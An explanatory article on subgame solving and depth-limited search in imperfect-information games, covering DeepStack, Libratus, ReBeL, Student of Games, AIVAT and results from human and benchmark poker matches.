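| Unsafe solving | Expensive | 148.3 |
| Maxmargin | Inexpensive | 122.0 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | Inexpensive | 119.1 |

The blueprint lacked only one bet size, three-quarters of the pot, which lay midway between two sizes it included. Translation with the pseudo-harmonic formula treated that bet as half the pot with probability 3/7 and as the full pot with probability 4/7, so the player's reply never fit the real pot. This made the player almost twice as exploitable as one who folds every hand. Every form of subgame solving cut exploitability roughly tenfold or more.

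Reach-Maxmargin did better in the inexpensive form than in the expensive one, even though the inexpensive form solves less of the game. Maxmargin also beat Resolving in this test, although Brown and Sandholm usually found Resolving better when the payoffs are estimates. Maxmargin is more sensitive to errors in the estimates, and it probably did better here because they were unusually accurate, since the blueprint kept every card distinct and left out only one bet size. Brown and Sandholm did not try distributional payoffs here because they thought the values were probably quite accurate already.

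Estimates from a full hold'em blueprint with card buckets would be worse, and the test does not measure how much that matters. The test also leaves out bets far from any size in the blueprint, such as a tenth of the pot or eight times the pot. Some of the remaining 119 mbb/h may come from the player's inability to make the three-quarter bet itself rather than from its replies. The solver also always worked through to the end of a short game. In full hold'em, an unfamiliar bet before the flop leaves three more rounds to solve, which is far too much to do during a hand without a coarse model or some way to stop early.

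## How can the solver stop before the end of the game?

In depth-limited solving, a poker program looks ahead a limited number of moves, often to the end of the current betting round, and estimates the value of each position where it stops, as a chess program does. Libratus always solved to the end of the hand, which took too much computation to do before the turn. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) point out in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that Libratus's precomputed strategy for the first half of the game required millions of core hours and terabytes of memory.

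The estimates are harder to make than in chess, because with hidden information a position has no value of its own.

### Why a position has no single value

Brown and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss that involves scissors counts double. Player 1 chooses first, in secret, and then Player 2 chooses. Player 1's points are:

| Player 1's choice | Player 2 replies Rock | Player 2 replies Paper | Player 2 replies Scissors |
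|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

In equilibrium, both players choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against that mix, each of Player 1's choices earns 0 on average.

In chess, a solver can find the best move by looking one move ahead and giving each position its equilibrium value. The same procedure fails in a version of rock-paper-scissors where scissors beats paper for 2 points. All three positions after Player 1's move are worth 0, so the solver treats every strategy as equally good, including "always paper", which loses every game to an opponent who plays scissors.

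But rock is worth 0 only while Player 2 keeps to the 40/40/20 mix, and Player 2's best reply depends on how often Player 1 makes each choice. If Player 1 always chose rock, Player 2 would always reply with paper, and rock would be worth −1. If Player 1 chose paper nearly every time, Player 2 would reply with scissors, and the occasional rock would be worth +2.

### Values that depend on both ranges

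One remedy is to feed the missing information into the estimate, so that the value of a public state depends on both players' ranges. In the example, Player 1's secret choice takes the place of a private hand. If Player 1 chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and Player 2 gives the best reply, Player 1 gets

$$V(r,p,s)=\min(p-2s,\;2s-r,\;2r-2p).$$

This is 0 at the equilibrium mix and negative everywhere else, so a one-move search that maximizes V finds the right strategy.

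CFR needs a separate value for each choice. If its current strategy is half rock and half paper, Player 2's best reply is paper. Against paper, rock earns −1, paper 0 and scissors +2, so CFR moves probability toward scissors. This changes the range, so the solver needs new values on the next iteration.

A network needs both players' ranges to supply these numbers. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026), a position does not have a well-defined value given only the public history. Giving the network one player's private card as well does not help, because the opponent cannot act on that card.

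*Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues, 2019) proves that depth-limited CFR works if and only if the value function is correct both for situations the current strategy reaches and for those that would arise if one player deviated from it. In the example, the crucial value belonged to scissors, which the current strategy never chose. A function that rated scissors at −5 would still give the correct average for a player who mixes rock and paper, but CFR would never try scissors. The paper also proves that the values at one public state do not depend on play at other public states, and that in general no finer division of the game has this property.

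The correct values need not be unique. When Player 1 plays exactly 40/40/20, every reply is equally good for Player 2. If Player 2 mixes in the same proportions, Player 1's three choices are all worth 0. If Player 2 always plays rock, they are worth 0, +1 and −2, which also averages 0 over Player 1's range. A network trained on such examples therefore has no single target to learn. Kovařík and colleagues flagged this as a possible difficulty but did not encounter it in their experiments.

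### DeepStack's networks

DeepStack, a 2017 program by Moravčík and colleagues, uses neural networks as value functions for hold'em. One gives values at the start of the flop and another at the start of the turn. From the turn on, DeepStack solves to the end of the hand, so it needs no estimates. A third network speeds up play before the flop by predicting the flop network's average output over all 22,100 possible flops.

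DeepStack's neural network takes as input the pot, as a fraction of the players' chips, and both players' ranges, with the hands sorted into 1,000 buckets that depend on the face-up cards. It passes these through seven layers of 500 units each and outputs a counterfactual value for every hand of both players, as a fraction of the pot. The buckets make only these estimates less precise, because DeepStack treats each of its hands separately when it chooses an action.

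One player's gain is the other's loss, so the two players' average values should sum to zero, but a network's raw outputs need not satisfy this. A last step therefore averages each player's values over that player's range and subtracts half the sum of the two averages from every value. If the averages are 0.30 and −0.26 of the pot, their sum is 0.04, so the step subtracts 0.02 from every value of both players, and the averages become 0.28 and −0.28. The team trained the network with this step in place.

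The team created the training examples by solving random situations in advance. For the turn network they solved ten million, each with 1,000 iterations of CFR+ and only four actions (fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in). This took more than 175 processor-core years. For the flop network they solved one million, using the finished turn network to value the positions where the lookahead stopped.

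The random ranges had to cover those CFR might produce before reaching a solution, including ranges from poor strategies. To generate each range, the team sorted the hands by strength, split them into a weaker and a stronger half, divided the probability between the halves at random, and repeated this within each half down to single hands.

On situations outside the training set, the average error (measured as Huber loss) was 0.026 of the pot for the turn network and 0.034 for the flop network. The flop network's error on its training examples was only 0.008, which suggests that a million examples were too few. Moravčík and colleagues say these figures may overstate the errors, since a prediction can be counted as wrong when it matches a different, equally valid equilibrium.

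### Continual re-solving

DeepStack has no blueprint. Each time it has to act, it solves a gadget game like Resolving from the current public state, picks an action and discards the strategy. Between decisions it keeps only its own range and one value per opponent hand, which serves as the limit in the next gadget game. At the start of a hand its range is uniform, and the limits come from a depth-limited solution of the game's opening. DeepStack updates both after its own actions and after new cards, but not after the opponent's actions.

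The limits can stay unchanged after the opponent acts, even though the action reveals something about its hand. Suppose that with a certain hand the opponent could get 5 chips by betting and 3 by checking. Its value before the decision is 5, and that stays the limit whichever it chooses. If it checks, the program may now let this hand win 5 instead of 3, but the opponent gains nothing because it could have had 5 by betting. Moravčík and colleagues prove that such looser limits do not raise exploitability. The extra 2 chips are what Reach subgame solving calls a gift, and DeepStack can return them without calculating them separately.

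Libratus took its own range and the opponent's values at the start of a subgame from the blueprint. DeepStack takes both from its own previous solution and uses neural networks to estimate the values beyond its lookahead, so it never needs a strategy for the whole game.

### The error bound, and what voids it

If the value function's error is below ε and every solve runs for T iterations, Moravčík and colleagues prove that DeepStack's exploitability is less than

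$$k_1\varepsilon+\frac{k_2}{\sqrt T},$$

where k₁ and k₂ depend only on the game. The error ε is a sum over hands, measured against the closest equilibrium. A more detailed version of the theorem gives the bound after d re-solves as

$$(d+1)\frac{k}{\sqrt T}+(2d+1)\,j\,\varepsilon .$$

The first solve adds k/√T + jε to the bound. Each re-solve adds k/√T + 2jε, with jε counted twice because the network's errors affect both the limits carried over and the new lookahead. After four re-solves the bound is 5k/√T + 9jε. Quadrupling the number of iterations T would halve the first term and leave the second unchanged, so beyond some point only a better network lowers the bound much. The theorem doesn't specify k and j, so it can't be used to calculate a bound in mbb/h.

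Limits that are too high and limits that are too low both add to exploitability, by a combined total of at most the sum of the absolute errors.

The theorem assumes that the lookahead includes every legal action, but DeepStack's includes only fold, call, two or three bet sizes and all-in. With every bet size included, a lookahead of four actions has up to 10^17 decision points. The short list cuts this to about 10^7, which a single graphics card can solve in under five seconds. Moravčík and colleagues state that leaving out actions voids the guarantee. The limits are now the values of an opponent who can use only the listed bets, and they are too low if the opponent could do better with some hand by making another bet.

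The effect of short lists was measured on 100 random river situations, using a long solve with nine bet sizes as the ground truth. With only a pot-sized bet and all-in, the summed error in the values was 25.5 mbb/h after 1,000 iterations. The full list had an error of 18.1 after the same number of iterations, with a tree nine times as large. Replacing the pot-sized bet with a half-pot bet raised the error to 58.2, so the choice of sizes matters.

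DeepStack departs from the theory in two other ways:

- The theorem requires the opponent's values against a perfect reply, but DeepStack carries forward the values from its own self-play. In smaller games this usually made the strategy less exploitable. Each approximate solve concedes a little more to the opponent, and the self-play values, which are slightly too low, may offset that.
- When DeepStack is first to act in a new betting round, its gadget game forces the opponent, with probability 0.9, to enter with a hand drawn from an estimated range. This speeds up the solving but gives up safety if the estimate is wrong.

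Local best response wins thousands of milli-big-blinds per hand (mbb/h) against older programs but failed to exploit DeepStack. However, it is too crude a test to replace the missing guarantee.

### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

Brown and colleagues' 2018 method, which does not use ranges, lets the opponent choose one of several complete strategies for the rest of the game where the lookahead stops. The payoff is what that strategy earns on average against the program's blueprint. The opponent must make the same choice in all situations it cannot tell apart.

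In the rock-paper-scissors example, Player 2 could choose among "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors". The solver then has the full table of payoffs and finds the 40/40/20 mix. If the choices were only "always rock" and "always paper", the solver would play paper 80% of the time and scissors 20%, with a calculated average win of 0.4 points a game. A real opponent could always play scissors and win an average of 1.6 points a game.

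Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) prove that the solver can find an equilibrium strategy for the subgame if it knows the payoffs, where the lookahead ends, against every deterministic strategy the opponent could play from there. Those payoffs must assume that the program itself plays an equilibrium strategy. If the subgame starts in mid-game, the solver also needs the usual limits on the opponent's values. Poker has far too many deterministic strategies to list, but a short list can still represent many of them because the opponent chooses separately in each information set where the lookahead ends. With ten strategies and 100 such sets, there are 10^100 combinations.

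The researchers tried two ways of making the list of opponent strategies. The first distorts the blueprint. If the blueprint folds 10% of the time, calls 60% and raises 30%, multiplying the fold probability by ten and rescaling gives a strategy that folds about 53% of the time. Similar distortions favour calling and raising. All of these would do as well as the original against an exact equilibrium, so they are reasonable strategies for an opponent to adopt. In the second way, the list starts with only the blueprint. The solver solves the lookahead, computes the opponent's best reply to the solution, adds that reply to the list and repeats.

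One test used a shortened hold'em that ends after the flop betting. The opponent bet three-quarters of the pot, and the blueprint contained only half-pot and full-pot bets. The solver looked ahead to the end of the first betting round. With a single continuation strategy, the resulting strategy was more exploitable than the one produced by translating the bet to a size in the blueprint. With 16 continuation strategies, it was nearly as good as if the blueprint had included the bet from the start. Solving to the end of the game would have given a slightly better strategy, but the subgame would have been about 10,000 times as large.

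Their hold'em program, Modicum, used ten continuation strategies at the end of the first round and four at the end of the second. It ran on a four-core processor and beat two earlier computer champions. The same paper compares this approach with DeepStack's:

| | Values that depend on both ranges (DeepStack) | Several continuation strategies (Modicum) |
|---|---|---|
| Network input in hold'em | more than 2,000 numbers | 34 numbers |
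| Network output | more than 1,000 numbers | 4 numbers |
| Values needed at each stopping point | new ones on every iteration | one set for the whole solve |
| Advance computation | over 1,000,000 core hours | 700 core hours |
| Near-equilibrium blueprint | not needed | needed |
| Cost of more precision during play | none | grows with the number of strategies |

Much of the difference in advance computation arises because a continuation strategy is a reply to one fixed strategy, while DeepStack's networks have to predict equilibrium values for any pair of ranges. Computing an equilibrium of a large game takes roughly 1,000 times as much computation as computing a best reply. The saving depends on having a good blueprint, and for some games nobody has one. Kovařík and colleagues show that the continuation-strategy method is a special case of their theory, in which the value function has to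 be valid only against a restricted set of strategies.

### ReBeL: learning the values by self-play

Most of the random situations DeepStack trained on would never come up in play. In *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) compare this to learning Go from boards with stones placed at random. Their algorithm, ReBeL, instead generates its training situations by playing against itself.

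One way to stop early relies on converting a game with hidden information into one without it. For example, in a game where each player gets one of 52 cards and may fold, call or raise, the cards can instead be shown only to a referee. On each turn, the player announces the probability of taking each action with each card, and the referee picks an action at random using the probabilities for the card the player actually holds. Both players hear the announcements, so after each action they can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each card. The two games are strategically identical, but in the second, neither player knows anything the other doesn't.

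A position in the second game, called a public belief state, consists of the public events and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player's card. It has a unique value in any two-player zero-sum game, just as a position in chess does. A move consists of 156 probabilities, so there are far too many possible moves for a program to try one by one. ReBeL therefore runs CFR on the original game and uses public belief states only to value the points where the lookahead stops.

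This works because the values of the separate hands give the slope of the belief state's value, as the first theorem of Brown and colleagues shows, so they point toward better strategies. In rock-paper-scissors with half rock and half paper, V equals 2s − r. Its slopes in r, p and s are −1, 0 and +2, the same numbers CFR used earlier to shift toward scissors.

Training proceeds as follows:

1. The program builds a lookahead from the current public belief state. In hold'em it extends to the end of the betting round.
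2. It runs T iterations of CFR, and on each one the value network supplies new values for the current strategies.
3. It adds the average values at the top of the lookahead to the network's training examples.
4. It picks one of the iterations at random and follows that iteration's strategies to a point where the lookahead stops. One player makes a random move a quarter of the time, for variety. The program then returns to step 1 from there, until the game ends.

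The rules give the exact payoffs at the end of the game, and accurate values spread backward from there. By the second theorem, an idealized network that stores every example perfectly has an error of at most C/√T for any belief state that could come up in play, where C depends on the game.

ReBeL still has to guess the opponent's range, because a real opponent does not announce its probabilities. Suppose Player 2 runs CFR on Player 1's choice in rock-paper-scissors and gets 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors. "Always paper" is a best reply, but an opponent who expects it wins 2 points a game with scissors. Earlier programs used gadget games to deal with this or took the risk. ReBeL instead picks a random iteration of CFR, as in training, and assumes that both players used that iteration's strategies. Different iterations lead Player 2 to different replies, which average out to the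 equilibrium mix. An opponent who knows the method still does not know which iteration the program picked. On average, this gives an approximate equilibrium with an error proportional to that of the value network (Theorem 3).

The experiments did not follow the theory exactly. They used a faster variant of CFR whose soundness the team left as an open question, and in hold'em the program considered at most nine actions, chosen by hand.

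In a version of hold'em that starts on the turn, ReBeL was about as hard to exploit as the strategy from 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game. The same network trained on uniformly random ranges learned nothing useful. DeepStack had avoided that failure by using card buckets and more realistic random ranges. Random training does not always fail, though. Kovařík and colleagues used it in three games and did about as well as with exact subgame solutions.

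In three versions of Liar's dice, ReBeL's exploitability was between 0.015 and 0.024, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for CFR run on the whole game for the same number of iterations. These versions are small enough to solve outright, while ReBeL is meant for games too large for that.

### Student of Games: a search tree that grows

DeepStack and ReBeL fix the depth of their lookahead in advance. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021), in *Student of Games*, describe a program that extends it where that seems most useful, as AlphaZero does in chess and Go. Its search, growing-tree CFR, begins with the current public state and those directly after it, and then alternates between two phases:

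- In the regret phase, it runs CFR on the tree built so far, and a network values the public states at the edge.
- In the expansion phase, it draws private hands from the ranges and plays a simulated game down the tree. Half of the weight in choosing actions goes to CFR's average strategy. The other half goes to a rule from AlphaGo, which combines the estimated values with the network's own suggestions. When the simulation reaches a public state outside the tree, the program adds it.

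In chess and Go the program adds only the most promising next move, because one good move is enough, but in poker it adds every legal move because an equilibrium strategy may have to mix several. For hold'em it made ten expansions per decision, with 100 passes of CFR for each. Every pass visits the whole tree, which keeps growing, so the computing time grows with the square of the number of iterations.

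DeepStack can leave its limits unchanged after an opponent's action because both players see every bet. In Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a hidden player, some moves are secret, and the last search tree may not contain the current public state. In that case, Student of Games returns to the latest public state in that tree, adds the path from there to the current state, and solves with the limits stored for the earlier state.

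Schmid and colleagues prove that after one initial solve and D re-solves the exploitability is at most

$$(5D+2)\left(F\varepsilon+N\,U\sqrt{\frac{A}{T}}\right).$$

Here F is the largest number of public states at the edge of the tree, ε is the error of the value network, N is the largest number of information sets inside the tree, U is the largest difference between the values of two strategies, and A is the largest number of actions. The bound grows only linearly with the length of the game. But the theorem treats F and N as fixed maximums, and a tree that keeps growing raises both. If N rose in proportion to T, the second term would increase, so in a large game the theorem does not guarantee that more search time always helps.

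They also argue that training converges to the right values, given unlimited iterations and a network that can memorize an exponential number of situations. In the small game of Leduc hold'em, both more training and more search lowered exploitability.

ReBeL's guarantee requires using the same search algorithm in play as in training. Student of Games instead uses a gadget game to enforce its limits, so it can use any network of this kind and search much longer in play than it did in training.

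### Searches that have to fit together

Schmid and colleagues also draw on research into sound search that Michal Šustr and others published in 2020. A stored strategy always gives the same probabilities in the same situation, but a program that searches may not, because its answer can depend on the time available, on random draws and on earlier searches. Šustr's group distinguished two standards. Local consistency requires the play in each information set to belong to some equilibrium, while global consistency requires the play in all of them to belong to the same one.

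In the variant of Coin Toss where a public coin flip after Play leads to one of two identical subgames, Player 2 plays perfectly by always guessing Tails in the first subgame and guessing each side half the time in the second. The reverse strategy is also perfect. A program that uses the first strategy in the first subgame and the reverse strategy in the second always guesses Tails. Player 1 can then win an average of 25 cents, even though each guess belongs to a perfect strategy.

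Limits carried over from one earlier solution keep the strategies in different subgames consistent with each other. If that solution was to guess Tails in the first subgame and split guesses in the second, the limits allow only those strategies when the program solves either subgame again. Schmid and colleagues therefore call their search globally consistent, in contrast to Online Outcome Sampling, an earlier search method that guarantees only local consistency.

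### Later work on imperfect value functions

Value functions normally assume that both players play perfectly beyond the depth limit, so even an exact one doesn't account for the mistakes a weak opponent may make there. For example, if an opponent folds too often on the river, a program that looks ahead only to the end of the flop betting has no reason to steer toward the river. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) presents a method that exploits mistakes both before and after the limit and remains robust against an opponent who makes none.

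Maxmargin can do worse than Resolving even with exact values, so a better network is not enough to decide which gadget game to use. To compare the gadgets in depth-limited matches, Kubíček and colleagues trained ten value functions that let both players choose a continuation strategy at the depth limit. They judged each gadget by its worst result against the others, a measure they call a very limited substitute for exploitability.

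The same paper discusses a "full gadget", which also uses a value function for the parts of the game that the opponent could have entered instead. This supplies the outside information that Resolving and Maxmargin lack. However, the function is hard to train, and the gadget game grows with the length of the game.

*PokaiTrainer* (2026), a program for competitive Pokémon battles, started from ReBeL and ended up close to Student of Games. It simplifies the beliefs by treating the program's own hidden choices as known to the opponent. The network then has to track only what the opponent may be hiding, but it estimates values for a game in which the opponent has more information than in the real one.

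In hold'em, a network can take the players' full ranges as input because each player has only 1,326 possible hands. ReBeL's network takes 2,660 numbers, and 2,652 of them are the two ranges. Brown and colleagues call the size of this input ReBeL's most prominent limitation, since it grows in proportion to the number of information sets in a public state. They consider the approach unworkable for Recon Chess, a form of chess in which the players see little of each other's moves.

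## What did the heads-up no-limit poker matches show?

Between 2015 and 2017, three programs played long matches against professionals. Claudico lost, and DeepStack and Libratus won. The two winners did far more of their computing during play than Claudico did, so the matches are the best-known evidence for subgame solving. The matches are hard to compare, because the opponents differed in skill and the programs differed in several ways.

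| Program | Date | Opponents | Hands | Program's result (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico | April–May 2015 | 4 heads-up specialists | 80,000 | −91.6 |
| DeepStack | November–December 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | +492 |
| Libratus | January 2017 | 4 heads-up specialists | 120,000 | +147 |

### Why researchers chose this game

By 2016, programs had beaten the best human players at checkers, chess and Go, where both sides see the whole board. Heads-up no-limit hold'em has roughly as many decision points as Go (more than 10^160, against about 10^170) and adds hidden cards. The two-player form also produces a clear winner, whereas at a larger table players could collude, or one weak player's mistakes could make a mediocre player look strong. Both players start every hand with the same number of chips, so each hand is a separate sample of the same game. The Annual Computer Poker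 Competition, which began in 2006, had already set the rules and supplied rival programs to test against.

### Separating skill from luck

Luck makes a player's edge hard to measure in this game. Over 44,852 hands, DeepStack's margin had a 95% confidence interval of ±220 mbb/h, so the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds. With that much spread, it would take nearly 900,000 hands to show that a player has an edge of 50 mbb/h, the margin professionals aim for. Libratus's four opponents would have needed almost five months to play that many at their 2017 pace.

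One way to reduce the effect of luck is to deal every hand twice with the cards reversed. Ganzfried gives an example in which one human holds a pair of aces against the computer's kings and wins $5,000. The human's partner, in another room, gets the kings against the computer's aces and loses $10,000. The computer played the situation better because it won more with the aces and lost less with the kings, though the first result alone looks like a human success.

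Duplicate dealing does not remove the luck in the players' own random choices, such as a rare bluff at a bad moment. Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, introduced a method that corrects for part of this too. It needs the strategy of at least one player, usually the program, and a function u that estimates how much each situation is worth. It works as follows:

1. For every card dealt and every choice the program made at random, it takes the average of u over everything that could have happened and subtracts u for what did happen. It adds this correction to the result of the hand.
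2. It replaces the program's actual cards with all the cards the program might have held, weighted by how likely the program was to play each of them this way. The opponent could not see the program's cards and would have acted the same.

In simplified form, the corrected result is

$$\text{result}+\sum_{\text{random events}}\big(\mathbb{E}_a[u(a)]-u(a_{\text{observed}})\big).$$

Suppose the program is waiting for a card that comes one time in four. The hand is worth an estimated 800 chips if the card comes and −200 if it does not, an average of 50. The correction is 50 − 800 = −750 if the card comes and 50 − (−200) = +250 if it does not. The average correction is 1/4 × (−750) + 3/4 × 250 = 0, and it would still be zero if both estimates were wrong. Poor estimates leave more luck in the result but do not favour either player. Players also cannot improve their score by changing their play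 to suit the method.

Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million no-limit hands between two copies of a weak program. The estimates it used came from a very small abstraction that did not distinguish between most card situations. Even so, the standard deviation fell by more than 68%, compared with 39% for the best combination of earlier methods. With a standard deviation about a third as large, a match needs only about a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

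The estimates have to be fixed before the match. Kim and Sandholm (2026) showed why in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, using 10,000 hands played by the six-player program Pluribus and its human opponents. When they chose estimates to minimize the spread in those same hands, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/h, which is impossible when one player's winnings are another's losses. By choosing estimates to influence the significance test, they could "prove" both that a player had won and that the same player had lost. DeepStack's evaluation avoided this problem because its estimates came from networks trained before the match.

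### Claudico

Claudico, built at Carnegie Mellon University, was an improved version of the program that won the 2014 computer competition. Computing its blueprint took several months on 961 processor cores. Claudico followed the blueprint until the river, the last betting round, and solved only that round during play, without a safety guarantee.

Doug Polk, Dong Kim, Bjorn Li and Jason Les each played 20,000 hands against Claudico at a casino in Pittsburgh, with duplicate dealing. Several rankings put Polk first in the world at this form of poker. Each player received at least $10,000, and they split another $60,000 according to how far each finished ahead of the worst of the four.

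The humans won 732,713 chips in total. Li won about 529,000 of them, while Les lost about 80,000. The margin was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%, even with duplicate dealing and 80,000 hands. It was also not unusually large for a match between strong players. In 2013, for example, Polk beat another professional by 247 mbb/h over 15,000 hands.

Polk told Ganzfried that he considered the river the strongest part of Claudico's game. This is one opponent's opinion, but it fits with the program's two bad folds after misreading the pot, both of which came before the river.

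The river solver also had a flaw in how it chose bluffs. Claudico sometimes bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700 with a hopeless hand. Such a bluff works best with cards that make the opponent's strongest hands less likely. If three spades are face up, for example, holding the three of spades rules out some of the opponent's flushes, while holding the three of clubs does not. The solver grouped hands by their chance of winning, so it treated these two hands the same and Claudico bluffed equally often with each. The team therefore removed the largest bets partway through the match. Kim later told Ganzfried that, by the humans' analysis, Claudico had been making money with them.

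### DeepStack

The International Federation of Poker helped recruit DeepStack's opponents, 33 players from 17 countries. Moravčík and colleagues asked each to play 3,000 hands online within four weeks. They offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars to the three players with the best luck-corrected results among those who finished.

DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/h in chips. With AIVAT, the estimate was 486 ± 40, more than 20 standard deviations above zero. AIVAT changed the individual results more. Martin Sturc, the best finisher, won 515 ± 575 mbb/h in chips from DeepStack over 3,000 hands, but according to AIVAT he had been lucky, and his expected result was a loss of 70 ± 119. Phil Laak lost 774 mbb/h in chips, but the AIVAT estimate of his loss was only 212. Eleven players completed 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

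Brown and Sandholm, who built Libratus, object that these professionals did not specialize in heads-up play. Anyone who described themselves as a professional when registering could play. The results support the objection, since two of the players who finished lost more than 1,000 mbb/h even after the correction for luck, and folding every hand would have lost only 750. The other 22 players did not finish, and players with no prospect of a top-three place had no financial reason to play well.

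The results against the best finishers are better evidence. DeepStack beat four of them by between 70 and 170 mbb/h, and its lead was statistically significant against three of the four. This suggests that DeepStack was stronger than competent professionals, but not how it would have done against specialists like Kim or Polk. Brown and Sandholm also point out that DeepStack was never shown to beat earlier top programs.

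### Libratus

Libratus has three parts. It follows the blueprint in the first two betting rounds. The nested subgame solver takes over on the turn, or earlier if no more bets are possible. The self-improver adds to the blueprint between playing days.

The self-improver covered a gap left by the other two parts. In the first two rounds, Libratus still rounded unfamiliar bets to a size in its blueprint, so an opponent who found a bet size that it answered poorly could have used that size repeatedly. Every night, Libratus ranked its opponents' first-round bet sizes by how often they were used and how far they were from the nearest size in the blueprint. It picked three and computed replies to them. By morning, it added the replies that had converged well enough.

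For some of these sizes, the computation also allowed the opponent a standard bet, so the replies did not depend on the opponent always choosing the new size. For others, it left the standard bet out. This is riskier, and Libratus used those replies only if the opponent chose the new size most of the time.

Many poker programs adapt by looking for an opponent's mistakes, which can make the programs exploitable. Libratus used its opponents' bets mainly to decide where to spend its computing time. The new replies it computed to those bets approximated equilibrium play, so they improved its play against any opponent.

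The match ran from January 11 to 30, 2017. Libratus played Dong Kim, Jason Les, Daniel McCauley and Jimmy Chou. Kim and Les had also played Claudico. Each player received at least $20,000, and they shared another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst performer. Libratus finished about 1.76 million chips ahead and beat each of the four.

Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002 for Libratus's winning margin of 147 mbb/h, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±80. The calculation treats the hands as independent, although both sides adapted during the match. A modest correction for this would not change the conclusion that Libratus was the better player. The size of its advantage is less certain, and could plausibly have been as low as 70 mbb/h or as high as 225.

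### Libratus without subgame solving

Brown and Sandholm tested Libratus with its subgame solver switched off against Baby Tartanian8, the program that won the 2016 computer poker competition, but nobody ran that test against the professionals.

| Version of Libratus | Result against Baby Tartanian8 (mbb/h, 95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −8 ± 15 |
| Blueprint with its least likely actions removed in the last two rounds | +18 ± 21 |
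| Nested subgame solving, using only Baby Tartanian8's bet sizes | +59 ± 28 |
| Nested subgame solving as in the human match | +63 ± 28 |

Subgame solving improved the result by about 71 mbb/h over the plain blueprint, and by about 45 mbb/h over the blueprint without its least likely actions. These gains are large, since Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next two programs in the competition by only 12 and 24 mbb/h. Most of the gain did not come from bets that Baby Tartanian8 had to translate, as the third row shows. Allowing Libratus other bet sizes added only 4 mbb/h, well within the margin of error.

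Removing unlikely actions also helped, because many of them remain only because the computation stopped too early. But removing them makes a strategy more predictable and therefore more exploitable. Baby Tartanian8 could not take advantage of that because it never adjusts to its opponent, but people do. The full version of Libratus did not use this step in the last two rounds.

For the same reason, the gain against people may have been larger than 71 mbb/h. In the first hours, a human might do about as well against a bare blueprint as Baby Tartanian8 did, but over 20 days four specialists would probably have found some large weaknesses like those that local best response found in other bucketed programs. The self-improver presumably also helped, but nobody measured how much.

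### What beating people does not show

A program faces only a few opponents in a match, and they have limited time, so they can miss large weaknesses. Polaris, for example, beat professionals at limit hold'em even though it was exploitable for 235 mbb/h.

Moravčík and colleagues therefore also tested DeepStack against local best response, which had won thousands of mbb/h from the bucketed programs. Local best response lost between 383 and 775 mbb/h in all four settings. In one of them it could choose among 56 bet sizes on the flop, the round where DeepStack relies most on its networks, and it lost 602 ± 214 mbb/h. Giving DeepStack more or fewer bet sizes made no clear difference.

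DeepStack evidently lacks the gross flaws of the older programs, but local best response is too crude to show how exploitable DeepStack is. Libratus has had no comparable test on the full game. Brown and Sandholm computed exploitability only for their shortened games, and they published pseudocode but not the program because people play the full game for money.

### Programs after Libratus

Developers mostly tested later programs against Slumbot, which uses a precomputed strategy and won the last computer competition in 2018. The organizers then ended the event. Its strict limits on computation no longer suited programs that reason during play, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026). Slumbot's creator, Eric Jackson, put it online in 2021 for anyone to play against.

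| Program | Margin over Slumbot (mbb/h) | Solves subgames during play |
|---|---|---|
| Modicum (2018) | 11 | yes |
| ReBeL (2020) | 45 | yes |
| Student of Games (2021) | 7 | yes |
| GTO Wizard AI (2022) | 194 ± 41 | yes |
| Network trained by Kubíček and colleagues (2026) | 13.5 ± 36.7 | no |

The margins against Slumbot are only roughly comparable, because Slumbot improved over the years. Student of Games won by the smallest margin, but it was not built only for poker. Modicum and ReBeL also beat Baby Tartanian8, by about 6 and 9 mbb/h.

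Brown and colleagues describe ReBeL's play as superhuman and stress that it used far less expert knowledge than any earlier poker program. Their evidence from play against humans is a 7,500-hand match with Dong Kim, which ReBeL won by 165 mbb/h with a standard deviation of 69. The win is statistically significant, but it came against a single opponent and in one-sixteenth as many hands as Libratus played.

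GTO Wizard AI has the largest margin by far. It combines neural networks with equilibrium-finding algorithms and computes its strategy during play. It beat Slumbot over 150,000 hands. Provost and colleagues, who work for the company that owns it, regard it as the strongest no-limit hold'em program. The company, which sells poker training tools, keeps the program private but lets researchers play their own programs against it, with AIVAT built in.

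The program in the last row of the table does not solve subgames. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games*, trained a single network by self-play on one graphics card. The network treats bet size as continuous instead of choosing from a fixed list. Without any search, it played about level with the latest version of Slumbot, a former champion, over 900,000 hands. It has not been shown to match programs that search.

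### Language models at the poker table

Provost and colleagues also tested general language models against GTO Wizard AI. Each model played 5,000 hands without outside tools, and all of them lost. GPT-4 lost 1,362 mbb/h, far more than it would have lost by folding every hand. GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting lost the least, at 160 ± 30 mbb/h. GPT-5.4 lost 178 ± 37 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 204 ± 86.

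GPT-5.3 misread the suits of its cards in about 2% of hands, and the mistake affected the rest of the hand. It also made strategic errors. When an opponent raised before the flop, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands, so any observant opponent would know that a second raise meant a very strong hand.

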